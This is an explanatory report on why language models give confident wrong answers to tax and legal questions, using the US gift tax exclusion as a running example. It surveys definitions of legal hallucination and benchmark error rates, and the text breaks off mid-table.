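# Confident errors by language models on tax law and other specialised legal questions

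## What happens when a language model answers a tax question

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them tax and legal questions. Many of the answers are right, but others contain a wrong figure, an outdated rule or a court case that does not exist, and they can read exactly like the right ones. A confident error is a wrong answer that shows no sign of doubt, whatever caused it. Tax law is useful for studying these errors because many of its questions have one correct answer that anyone can check.

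A simple tax question is "What is the US annual gift tax exclusion for 2026?" The exclusion is the amount one person can give another in a calendar year before the gift begins to count for federal gift tax. For 2026, it is $19,000. The IRS, the US federal tax agency, publishes the amounts for 2011 to 2026, and *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (Higham, 2026) reported the 2027 amount.

| Exclusion per recipient | Gifts made in |
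|---|---|
| $13,000 | 2011–2012 |
| $14,000 | 2013–2017 |
| $15,000 | 2018–2021 |
| $16,000 | 2022 |
| $17,000 | 2023 |
| $18,000 | 2024 |
| $19,000 | 2025–2026 |
| $20,000 | 2027 |

### From question to answer

Before the model can process the question, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words, so a token is on average a little over half a word. The string "$19,000" might become four tokens ("$", "19", "," and "000"), though models differ in where they cut. The model itself is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in the whole sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token that could come next. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities:

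p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose the answer so far reads "The annual gift tax exclusion for 2026 is $". In this made-up example, the model gives "19" a score of 4, "18" a score of 2, "20" a score of 1.5 and every other token a score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 82%, 11% and 7%. The program picks one token at random with those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. With these scores, about 18 answers in 100 would start with the wrong figure. Halving the temperature cuts that to about 2 in 100. But a low temperature helps only if the right token already scores highest. If "18" scored highest, the program would print the 2024 amount almost every time.

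Once the model has written "18", the comma and the zeros follow more or less automatically, and the sentence ends as smoothly as the correct one would have. Nothing in it shows that another number was also a candidate.

Nothing in this loop opens the IRS table. The model has no list of exclusions by year, only parameters that make some continuations more likely than others. Many recent models generate working before the answer, which gives them room to set out steps, but the working comes from the same loop and adds no outside facts. A lookup happens only if someone has attached a search tool. The model then generates a search request, separate software runs the search, and the results are added to the text the model is continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists web search and file search as tools, separate from the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an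 administrator can disable web search. Two people can therefore ask the same model the gift tax question and get one answer based on a current web page and one based on the parameters alone, perhaps in nearly identical words.

### Where the probabilities come from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training software runs through an enormous body of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely, by reducing the average of −log p(actual next token). This value is about 0.2 for a token given a probability of 82%, and about 2.2 for one given 11%. The model is trained to predict the text whether or not it is current, and the text contains every year's version of the law. *New Gift Tax Exclusions Announced* (Moore, 2022), on an Ohio State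 University site, correctly gives the gift tax exclusion for 2023 as $17,000. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still includes the $3,000 exclusion that was correct from 1955 to 1970. The training text therefore has many different amounts after almost the same phrase, with only the year to tell them apart.

A model's pretraining text stops at a date called the training cutoff. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both dates fall after October 9, 2025, when the IRS (2025) announced the 2026 exclusion, and before November 5, 2026, when the IRS (2026) released the adjustments for 2027. Neither model can have learned the 2027 figure in training, so without a search tool any number it produces for that year is an extrapolation. Some older models are in the same position for 2026. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date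 is Claude's training data?*, the data for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to August 2025, two months before the announcement. The last four amounts known by then were $16,000, $17,000, $18,000 and $19,000. Continuing that pattern gives $20,000 for 2026, which is wrong.

A model's knowledge also has no sharp cutoff. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, although its training data runs to July 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about each month for years afterwards, so the training data contains little text about its last few months.

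Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. A raw model might continue the gift tax question with four more questions, as an exam paper would. Training on questions paired with good answers makes a direct answer the most likely continuation. Domain fine-tuning uses examples from one field. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *SteuerLLM*, built a model for German tax law this way. They added new layers to a pretrained model, kept its original parameters fixed, and trained the enlarged model on general instruction data and on tax questions and answers they had generated from university examinations. Outside specialists cannot fine-tune every model. OpenAI marks fine-tuning as "not supported" for GPT-6 Astra.

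In retrieval, a search program finds documents that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. With the IRS announcement for 2026 in view, "19" is a much more likely continuation because the model can copy the number from the text. Someone or something still has to choose the documents. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) puts US federal and state income tax law at more than 75,000 pages. Even at 300 words a page, that is about 40 times what Claude Fable 5.1 can take in at once. If the search returns Moore's page instead of the current announcement, the model gets a clear, well-sourced figure for the wrong year.

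### Recalling, applying, calculating

Most tax questions ask for more than a number. Suppose a father gives each of his three adult children $30,000 in cash in 2026 and wants to know how much of the total exceeds the exclusion. To answer, a model has to do three jobs. It must recall the figure, $19,000, and the rule that goes with it. It must apply the rule to the facts, which here means seeing that the exclusion covers each recipient separately. Then it must calculate. Any one of these can go wrong while the other two go right:

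| What goes wrong | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × ($30,000 − $19,000) | $33,000 |
| Recall: the 2024 figure | 3 × ($30,000 − $18,000) | $36,000 |
| Application: one exclusion for the whole family | $90,000 − $19,000 | $71,000 |
| Calculation: a slip in the subtraction | $90,000 − $57,000 | $43,000 |

Application errors can be harder to spot than the one in the table. Suppose the father is married and the couple elect to split the gifts, so that each spouse counts as giving $15,000 to each child. According to the IRS's *Tax Tips to Help You Determine What Makes a Gift Taxable*, spouses who split a gift must file a gift tax return even if half of the gift is less than the exclusion. A model could recall the $19,000 exclusion and divide the gifts correctly, but still wrongly conclude that the couple have nothing to file because each half is below the exclusion.

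Bock and colleagues, who work at the tax software company Column Tax, gave models from mid-2025 all the data for 51 fairly simple federal returns. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to express a household income of $28,125 as a percentage of the federal poverty level. It correctly divided by $15,060 to get 186.75%, but it should have used a poverty figure of $14,580, which gives about 193%. The mistake carried through to later lines of the form. The figure it used is the 2024 guideline for a single person, while the tax credit uses the guideline from the year before. Bock and colleagues classify this as a calculation error, a category in which they include a good deal of faulty recall. Because the models are now old, these cases are better evidence that a model can calculate correctly with the wrong figure than of how often today's models fail.

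In another of their cases, Claude Opus 4 used the right tax brackets and did the arithmetic correctly, but applied the wrong method. It computed the tax on $26,000 of income for a head of household as 10% of the first $16,550 plus 12% of the remaining $9,450, or $2,789. The IRS instructions require anyone with taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table instead. The table works in steps of $50 and gives the tax on the middle of each step, which in this case is $2,792. The $3 difference is trivial, but it makes the return wrong.

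Calculation is the easiest of the three tasks to move from the model to other software. Tax companies have long used conventional software for it, and OpenAI lists a code interpreter, which runs programs, among the tools for GPT-6 Astra. But if the model recalls the wrong exclusion, the program will subtract it and the answer will still be wrong.

### Why tax law is hard to recall

An answer that is nearly right is often still useful in general knowledge, but tax amounts must be exact, and $18,000 is as wrong as $3,000 for the 2026 exclusion. The amounts also change on their own schedule. The 2027 announcement adjusted almost 70 provisions at once, and older pages stay online after each such release.

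The gift tax exclusion moves irregularly because of how Congress wrote it. Section 2503 of the U.S. Code, *Taxable gifts*, does not contain the number $19,000. It starts from $10,000, adds a cost-of-living adjustment, and rounds the result down to a multiple of $1,000. The adjustment is calculated under section 1(f)(3), with "calendar year 1997" substituted for a year printed there. The year to be replaced was 1992 in the U.S. Code (2011) and is 2016 in the current text. A model that retrieved only section 2503 would find $10,000, which is the base amount in the statute but not the exclusion that applies to a donor in 2026.

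The rounding explains why the exclusion did not change in 2026. A separate limit for gifts to a spouse who is not a US citizen starts from $100,000 and follows the same index, so it reflects smaller changes. It rose from $190,000 in 2025 to $194,000 in 2026, which puts the ordinary exclusion at about $19,400 before rounding. For 2027, Newsroom America's *IRS Releases 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026) gives $201,000 for the spouse limit, which is enough to raise the ordinary exclusion to $20,000. The two limits are also easy to confuse, because both are "annual exclusions" for gifts and in 2025 they were $19,000 and $190,000.

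Tuition and medical expenses that a donor pays for someone else are generally exempt from gift tax, whatever the amount, as are gifts to a spouse who is a citizen. The exclusion does not cover a "future interest", which is something the recipient cannot use or enjoy until later. The IRS is still adding exceptions. Its *Transfer Tax Safe Harbor for Certain Contributions to Trump Accounts* (2026) lets certain donors treat contributions to these new accounts as gifts covered by the exclusion. It dates from June 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff.

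All of this concerns one provision in one country. A donor who is neither a citizen nor a resident files a different form from other donors and cannot split gifts with a spouse. About 40 states have their own income tax codes, many with terms that resemble the federal ones. Wind and colleagues similarly describe German tax law as frequently amended and dense with cross-references and numerical rules, and say that a seemingly minor error can invalidate an otherwise plausible answer. A model trained on text from many jurisdictions has to distinguish these systems by cues as small as a place name or a form number, which users often leave out of their questions.

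These errors raise questions for anyone who relies on such answers. Why do they arise, and why are they stated without any sign of doubt? How can a user or developer detect them when the wrong sentence may differ from the right one by one digit? Does domain fine-tuning remove the errors or mainly change their form?

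## What counts as a hallucination in law

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as true, but researchers define the term differently. If a model gives the 2024 gift tax exclusion when asked for the 2026 figure, the answer is a hallucination under some definitions and an ordinary factual error under others.

### Unfaithful to what?

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) sorts legal hallucinations by what the answer is unfaithful to. The first kind is unfaithful to the prompt, meaning the question and any documents supplied with it. For example, a user might paste in the IRS announcement for 2026 and get a summary that misstates the exclusion as $18,000. The second kind is unfaithful to the training text. Dahl and colleagues imagine a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* that correctly gives the real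 name of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, even though nothing in the training text supports it. The third kind is unfaithful to the facts of the world, which in law means misstating the law.

Dahl and colleagues study only misstatements of the law, which they find in 58% to 88% of answers from the models of the time. They argue that lawyers can sometimes accept other kinds of hallucination, and may even want them. For example, a new analogy has no basis in the training text but may improve a brief.

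The three standards can also conflict. Suppose a user writes, "The gift tax exclusion for 2026 is $18,000, so how much of my $30,000 gift is above it?" The exclusion is $19,000, so the correct answer, "$11,000", contradicts the prompt, while "$12,000" is faithful to the prompt but wrong about the law. Dahl and colleagues point out that reducing one kind of hallucination can increase another.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a hallucination is output inconsistent with the prompt or the training text. It treats accuracy about the world separately, as factuality. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date but not a hallucination, because it matches the training text. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model reports that the document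 places them in Paris, the model has hallucinated, even though the Games were in Paris. The paper separates the two problems because their remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while supplying current documents improves factuality. The definition is hard to use in legal practice, though, because a lawyer usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training text.

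### Correctness and groundedness

Legal answers usually cite sources, and a source can be wrong even when the answer is right. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, therefore use two tests in their study of legal research tools. Correctness is whether the answer is accurate and relevant. Groundedness is whether the sources it cites support it. An answer is misgrounded if it cites a real source that does not support what it states. Crossing the two tests gives four combinations, shown here for the question "What is the gift tax exclusion for 2026?":

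| | The source supports the answer | The source does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | "$19,000", citing the IRS announcement for 2026 | "$19,000", citing a university page that gives $17,000 for 2023 |
| **The answer is wrong** | "$18,000", citing an undated page from 2024 that reads "the exclusion is $18,000" | "$18,000", citing the IRS announcement for 2026, which gives $19,000 |

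Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They check groundedness only for correct answers, since an incorrect one already counts as a hallucination. They call a correct answer with no citation "ungrounded" and class it as incomplete rather than as a hallucination, because it makes no false claim about a source.

Computer scientists often call an answer "grounded" if it is faithful to whatever documents the model received. The wrong answer taken from the undated page is grounded in this sense. Magesh and colleagues also require the source to be the right one for the question, so an answer that faithfully reports the law of the wrong state is misgrounded.

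Companies that sell legal research tools have used the word "hallucination" in still other ways. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues say can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would meet that standard. Magesh and colleagues consider misgrounded answers, which cite real sources that don't support their claims, potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A reader can catch one only by opening the source, understanding it, judging its authority and comparing it with the claim.

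### Errors of law and errors of process

Some legal tools now work as agents, which means that the model carries out a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a statute search, along the way. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, record an agent's errors in two layers. The substantive layer covers what the agent states about the law, and the agent layer covers how it got there. Together they contain seven categories and 27 types of error. The benchmark concerns Chinese law, but its categories fit gift tax too:

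| Layer | Category | Types | Gift tax example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Authority | 4 | Citing a section that does not exist |
| Substantive | Doctrine | 6 | Leaving out the exemption for tuition |
| Substantive | Procedural law | 5 | Giving the wrong deadline for the return |
| Substantive | Application to the facts | 4 | Inventing a fourth child |
| Agent | Planning and reasoning | 5 | Contradicting an earlier step |
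| Agent | Memory | 1 | Forgetting that the donor is married |
| Agent | Tools | 2 | Reading the wrong row of the IRS table |

Zhou and colleagues took 3,414 questions from existing test sets and recent Chinese judicial examinations. They kept a fixed-answer question only if six models all failed it on each of four attempts. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a checklist of possible legal errors, and legal experts corrected the checklist. A judging model read the agent's full work record, including its searches, and marked the errors.

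The best of the 18 agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a setup that alternates reasoning with tool use, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs, and the worst did so in 98.7%. Many of the questions were chosen because models had failed them, and one error of any type counts against the whole run, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary legal questions. The judging model agreed with human experts on only 86.9% of decisions, so some of the errors it marked were probably not errors.

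On the benchmark's questions with fixed answers, an average of 68% of the agents' correct answers came with at least one substantive error in the work behind them, and 37% came with at least one agent error. The share with a substantive error was similar for every agent, between 61% and 78%, but the share with an agent error ranged from 7% to 85%. For example, the gift tax exclusion is $19,000 in both 2025 and 2026, so an agent that reads the 2025 row by mistake still gives the right amount for 2026, and a test that scores only final answers would miss the mistake. If the agent reads the previous year's row again for 2027, its answer will be $1,000 too low.

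Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal appeared in the same run 2.8 times as often as they would by chance, so a reader who finds one has a reason to check for the other.

### Seven hard cases

The table below applies four definitions to seven errors. "Law" is Dahl and colleagues' test of whether an answer misstates the law. "Text" is Bang and colleagues' test, which checks an answer against the prompt and the training text. "Answer and source" is the definition Magesh and colleagues use. "Invented source" is the narrowest definition and covers only citations of cases, sections or rulings that do not exist. "Unclear" means the definition does not settle the case or the result depends on details.

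| Error | Law | Text | Answer and source | Invented source | Can a reader notice it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's threshold given for this year | Yes | Usually no | Yes | No | No |
| Right figure, invented section number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Real case cited for something it does not say | Yes | Usually yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Right rule, arithmetic slip | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes, if the working is there |
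| Another country's rule | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Correct rule, exception left out | Unclear | Usually no | Unclear | No | No |
| Firm answer on a point the courts dispute | Unclear | Usually no | Unclear | No | No |

The four definitions agree only on the invented section number. If an answer gives $19,000 and cites "section 2503(q)", the amount is right, but the section does not exist. Most readers would not know that from memory, but they could find out by searching the statute.

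The definitions differ most clearly on answers that give last year's threshold. In January 2027, a model trained on text up to June 2026 might answer, "The exclusion is $19,000." Bang and colleagues would call this outdated, because it matches the training text. If the model answers, "The exclusion for 2027 is $19,000," their definition would probably count it as a hallucination, because nothing in the training text supports the claim. Both answers mislead the user in the same way. LexAgentHallu has no separate type for outdated law.

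A real case cited for the wrong point is a standard example of a misgrounded answer. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a 2025 court filing that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for what a person must prove in a defamation claim, which the decision does not address. Readers might become suspicious if a case famous for something else were cited this way, but few know *Blackwell*.

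The arithmetic slip in the earlier example of a father's gifts to his three children is the easiest error to catch, because anyone can redo the subtraction. Magesh and colleagues would count the answer as a hallucination because it contains inaccurate information. But the model may not have misstated the law, since every rule in the answer is right.

When a model gives another country's rule, the answer may be true in that country. If a user in Germany asks about gift tax and gets the US exclusion, the dollar sign reveals the mistake, but a user in Canada, which also uses dollars, would not get that hint. Training text from the United States supports the figure, so the case is hard to classify under Bang and colleagues' definition.

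Scoring statements as true or false can miss the harm in leaving out an exception. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer could accurately cite the general rule of 30 days, but a party has 60 days when the opponent is a federal agency. Magesh and colleagues count an accurate but incomplete answer as correct, so an answer that only recites the general rule could pass, while one that tells this user the deadline is 30 days would be wrong. LexAgentHallu counts a missing exception only if it changes the outcome.

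Taranukhin and Shwartz propose asking whether legal authority warrants each important claim. The source must exist, support the claim, apply in the right jurisdiction, be current and have the legal status that the answer gives it. This test handles the missing exception well, because the 30-day rule does not apply to the user's case. They have tried it only on 18 short answers that they wrote themselves, so it is not yet clear how often the test would change the assessment of a real model.

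Their scheme also has a label for unsettled law. One of their examples is whether a court must dismiss a late bankruptcy appeal, which depends on the statute and on how courts in the region have ruled. A plain yes might be right only in some places, and where courts conflict there may be no correct answer to compare it with. Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if something in the training text supports it, but Taranukhin and Shwartz would fault the model for presenting a disputed position to the reader as settled.

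### How the definition changes the rate

Even the result of checking whether a cited provision exists depends on the database used. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked 400 answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of a database of statutes cited in court decisions. The share of citations that seemed to be hallucinations fell from 15–21% with the smaller version to 0.1–1.1% with the larger one, and the ranking of the four models changed. All 54 provisions missing from the smaller database turned out to be real. Only four were missing from the larger one, and Ovcharov could not determine whether one of those was invented or repealed.

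A study that counts only invented sources will also report a lower rate than one that counts misgrounded answers. Liu and colleagues count a citation as hallucinated if the case does not exist or if its name and reference belong to different cases. The *Blackwell* citation would not count as hallucinated under this definition, so they describe their rates as a lower bound.

The error rate also depends on the unit counted. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports error rates per mention of a source, 14.8% for laws and 66.9% for precedents. If errors were independent, about 55% of answers that mention five laws would contain at least one error in those mentions.

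Abstention, or declining to answer, can change which of two models looks more reliable. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not answer correctly. Suppose one model gets 90 questions right and 9 wrong, and abstains on 1. Another gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. The first gives fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is 90% (9 out of 10), compared with 40% (20 out of 50) for the second. The number of wrong answers matters most to someone relying on an answer. The hallucination rate also measures how often the model guesses when it should abstain.

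### Why "confident error" is often more useful

A taxpayer who gets the wrong exclusion from a model has the same problem whether the model relied on old training text, misread a document or subtracted incorrectly. The first things to establish are whether the answer is wrong and whether anything in it suggests checking. A "confident error" is a wrong answer with no such warning, and a user can apply the term without knowing the cause.

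Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, similarly argue that "hallucination" should mean only confident wrong answers, because when a model expresses doubt, the reader has a cue to check the answer. In their audit of 91 research papers, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

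Kim and colleagues also test whether rewording the question corrects a confident error. If a model gives $18,000 for 2026 but gives the correct figure, $19,000, when the user phrases the question differently, the right figure is accessible in the model, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". If no rewording produces the right figure, they call the error a "confabulation", which is likely to need outside information or retraining to correct. These labels apply to the question across all its wordings, but a user sees only one answer. If one rewording leads the model to say "I don't know" and none leads to the right answer, they label the question as uncertain, even though the user may have received a confident error in response to the original wording.

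Looking for confident errors does not replace testing for groundedness. A model may give the right figure but cite a section that does not exist. Its answer to the user's question is then correct, and only a check of the source reveals the problem. The term "confident error" also does not fit disputed law neatly, because the model's only fault there may be presenting an answer as certain.

### Objections to the word

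Some critics reject the word "hallucination" altogether. In people, it means perceiving something that is not there. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) keeps the word but accepts that language models' errors are fundamentally different. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) objects that the word suggests an occasional malfunction, when a model produces true and false statements by the same process and a person applies the label afterwards. The *Primer* prefers "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also prefers that term and applies it even to a chatbot's true statements.

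The objection is right about the process, but a term that covers both true and false answers cannot help a taxpayer tell them apart. "Indifferent" also describes a program as if it had an attitude. Other researchers prefer "fabrication", which fits an invented court case but not an outdated tax threshold.

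## How often models are wrong about tax and law

Published error rates for tax and legal questions run from under 10% to nearly 100%. They differ so widely because researchers tested different models on different questions, gave only some models search tools, and defined errors differently. Newer models have replaced those tested in 2024 and 2025, but the results from those years show which questions caused the most trouble.

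### Court cases in 2024

Dahl and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level, sampling evenly across years, so the set includes many old rulings that few people still read. They asked each model 14 kinds of question. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, reports more than 200,000 queries per model.

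Legal databases supplied the correct answers for nine kinds of question. The other five, such as what a case decided, had no recorded answer to compare with, so the researchers asked the model the same question twice and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses errors that the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate. When asked what a case decided, every model had a minimum error rate of 76% or more at every level of court.

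On the nine kinds with recorded answers, the overall error rate ranged from 69% for GPT 3.5 to 88% for Llama 2. The lower figure of 58% given earlier comes from the later journal version, in which Dahl and colleagues added ChatGPT 4. The averages hide large differences between questions and courts. These are the error rates for GPT 3.5 when the prompt included three worked examples:

| Question about a named case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
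|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0.0% | 64.1% | 87.0% |
| What is its citation? | 64.3% | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 84.9% | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| Name a case that it cites | 91.7% | 97.9% | 96.9% |
| Did it affirm or reverse the lower court? | 49.6% | 48.9% | Not asked |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because the prompt included the case's citation, and a Supreme Court citation refers to a series of volumes that prints only Supreme Court opinions, whereas a district court citation leaves 94 possible courts. In the last row, GPT 3.5 did no better than a coin toss.

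Among Supreme Court cases, errors were least common for decisions from 1953 to 1969 and most common for the oldest and newest ones. For GPT 3.5 and PaLM 2, errors fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of cases, measured by citations from other cases. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on those covering New York and California and on the specialised Federal Circuit, and generally worst on those in the middle of the country. The models' answers were therefore least reliable for ordinary cases in local courts.

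The models also tended to accept false premises in questions. Stanford HAI gives the example "Why did Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" Ginsburg did not dissent in that case, which affirmed a right to same-sex marriage. When the researchers asked about dissents that did not exist, GPT 3.5 supplied details for 39% of the Supreme Court cases and 78% of the appeals court cases. PaLM 2 did so every time. When asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled, GPT 3.5 gave an answer 82% of the time. Llama 2 almost never accepted the false premises, but often only because it denied that a real case or justice existed, and the researchers counted those replies as successes.

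To measure overconfidence, Dahl and colleagues took a model's answer at temperature 0 and then sampled ten more at temperature 1. They used the share that agreed with the first answer as the model's confidence. A model that repeats its first answer 80% of the time but is right only 30% of the time is overconfident by 50 points. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 points for PaLM 2, 11 for GPT 3.5 and 45 for Llama 2, and all three models tended to be overconfident.

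A model's answers can be unreliable even when the gap between its confidence and accuracy is small. PaLM 2 got 99.9% of district court citations wrong, but its gap on that question was only 0.1 points because the repeated samples almost never matched the first answer. A user who asked once would have seen a plausible citation and no sign that asking again would produce a different one.

### Simple tax returns in 2025

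Questions about court cases test recall, but *TaxCalcBench*, the July 2025 test of 51 simple returns described earlier, also requires models to apply the rules and do the calculations. Bock and colleagues asked four models to complete Form 1040, the main individual tax return. They ran each model four times at each of five settings that controlled how much working it could generate.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right in 32.35% of returns. Claude Opus 4 did so in 27.45%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 25.98% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 23.04%. When Bock and colleagues allowed an error of up to $5 on each line, the best score rose to 51.96%. Much of that difference comes from small tax-table errors like the $3 one described earlier.

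Gemini 2.5 Pro also got 81.22% of individual lines right, compared with a third of whole returns. If errors were independent, only about 12% of returns with ten checked lines would be entirely correct. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster. One wrong credit changes the total tax and then the amount owed, so several lines of the same return are wrong while other returns are unaffected.

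The researchers work for Column Tax, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that conventional tax software is still necessary. But the returns have definite answers. The models had no tax software or printed table in the test, so the result describes what models of that period could do alone.

### Corporate tax research in 2026

*Tax Agent Bench* (updated September 2026), from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tests models as agents on questions that a company's tax department might research. Each model has web search, a tool that looks up statutes and regulations by citation, two tools for downloading and searching documents, and a calculator. It has three hours to answer each question. Vals AI tested 18 models on 193 private questions, about 60% of them on federal corporate income tax.

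Tax experts wrote a list of required points for each question, which Vals AI calls checks. The average question has about 24, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A judging model, GPT 5.4, decides which checks an answer passes, and the rubric score is the weighted share. Roughly 40% of checks are "must-pass", such as naming the controlling section of the tax code. An answer that fails any one of these gets a rubric score of zero. Vals AI then adjusts for the citations:

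task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

Citation quality is the share of cited sources that are real, authoritative documents. Suppose a question has five checks with weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the first two are must-pass. An answer that misses only the third check earns 8 out of 10 points, or 80%. If its citation quality is 50%, the score is multiplied by 0.85 and falls to 68%. An answer that misses the first check scores zero, even if everything else is right.

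The citation check catches fabricated authorities but not misgrounded answers. Even an answer whose citations all fail keeps 70% of its rubric score.

Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.64%, at an average of about 29 minutes and $13.18 per question. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.06% and GLM 5.3 73.09%. On All-Pass, a stricter measure that counts only answers that satisfy every check, the three models score 49.22%, 45.60% and 39.90%. One missed check is enough to fail, so the leader's All-Pass score does not mean that half of its answers were false. A model that passed each of 24 independent checks 97% of the time would pass all of them only about 48% of the time. For Claude Fable 5.1 to reach 77.64% overall, its answers that failed All-Pass must have averaged at least 56%.

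Models now do best on calculation, where the top score is 87.97%. The top scores are lowest for preparing forms and filings (73.18%) and for disputes and procedure (71.08%), where a model has to work out which rules and rulings apply. The largest reported spread between models is in finding the right rule and its source, where GLM 5.3 scores 81.29% and GPT 5.5 scores 44.23%.

One public question shows how much the must-pass rule can matter. Some states let a partnership pay income tax itself and give each partner a credit for it. The question is how the New York and California versions of this credit differ for 2025, and whether a partner gets a refund if the credit exceeds the partner's own state tax. New York refunds the excess, while California only lets the partner carry it forward to later years.

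Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on this question. Eleven of them failed the same must-pass check, which concerns a partner who receives New York credits from more than one partnership, a situation the question does not mention. Claude Fable 5.1 covered it in part of one sentence, saying that such credits are added together, and scored 91%. Only Grok 4.6 passed all 18 checks. A model could score zero even if it answered correctly on refunds, which is what most readers would want to know about. Vals AI does not include this question in the overall scores.

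### Filing an individual return in 2026

*TaxLab* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, also tests models on individual taxes, using 55 invented taxpayers and the 2025 tax year. TaxCalcBench gave the model every fact at the start, but TaxLab leaves some out, and the model has to get them by questioning a simulated taxpayer. The simulated taxpayer answers only the specific question asked, so a model that doesn't ask about a second job, for example, will not learn about it. The model also has a fixed collection of IRS guidance, a blank return to fill in and a limit of 30 minutes.

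The team wrote a program of 3,142 rules to work out the correct returns. Each rule fills one field of a form and refers to its official source. A certified public accountant checked every rule against its source and reviewed all 55 cases. When a model gets a field wrong, the team can trace the error to a particular rule.

They report accuracy in three ways, using a set of key fields that an accountant selected:

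| Measure | What must be right | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Final Return Accuracy | The final outcome on Form 1040 | 81.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Compliance Field Accuracy | Each key field, counted separately | 91.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Perfect Filing Accuracy | Every key field in the return | 64.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

The first and third measures can differ for the same model because a wrong field does not always change the tax. For instance, a mistake in the medical deduction has no effect if the taxpayer is better off with the standard deduction. Since no model filed more than 64.0% of returns perfectly, at least 17.8% of Claude Fable 5.1's returns had the right outcome despite an error in at least one key field.

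The stronger models make most of their remaining errors on a few topics. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about medical and dental deductions 5.2 times as often as it was on average. Access to the IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points, or about four of the 55 cases. This is a useful gain, but many returns still had errors.

Models have clearly improved since the 32.35% score from 2025, but the 64.0% score doesn't necessarily mean they are twice as good, because the two tests use different returns, tools and checked fields.

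### A benchmark that stopped separating models

Vals AI no longer runs *TaxEval*, an older test, on new models because it considers performance on it "saturated". Scores have stopped improving, but they are not close to 100%. The top score on the current version, TaxEval v2, is 80.38%, by Muse Spark 1.2. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scores 74.53% on its 1,223 test questions, and Claude Fable 5.1, released almost two years later, scores 75.96%.

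The two Vals AI benchmarks give very different pictures of the same models:

| Model | TaxEval v2 | Tax Agent Bench |
|---|---|---|
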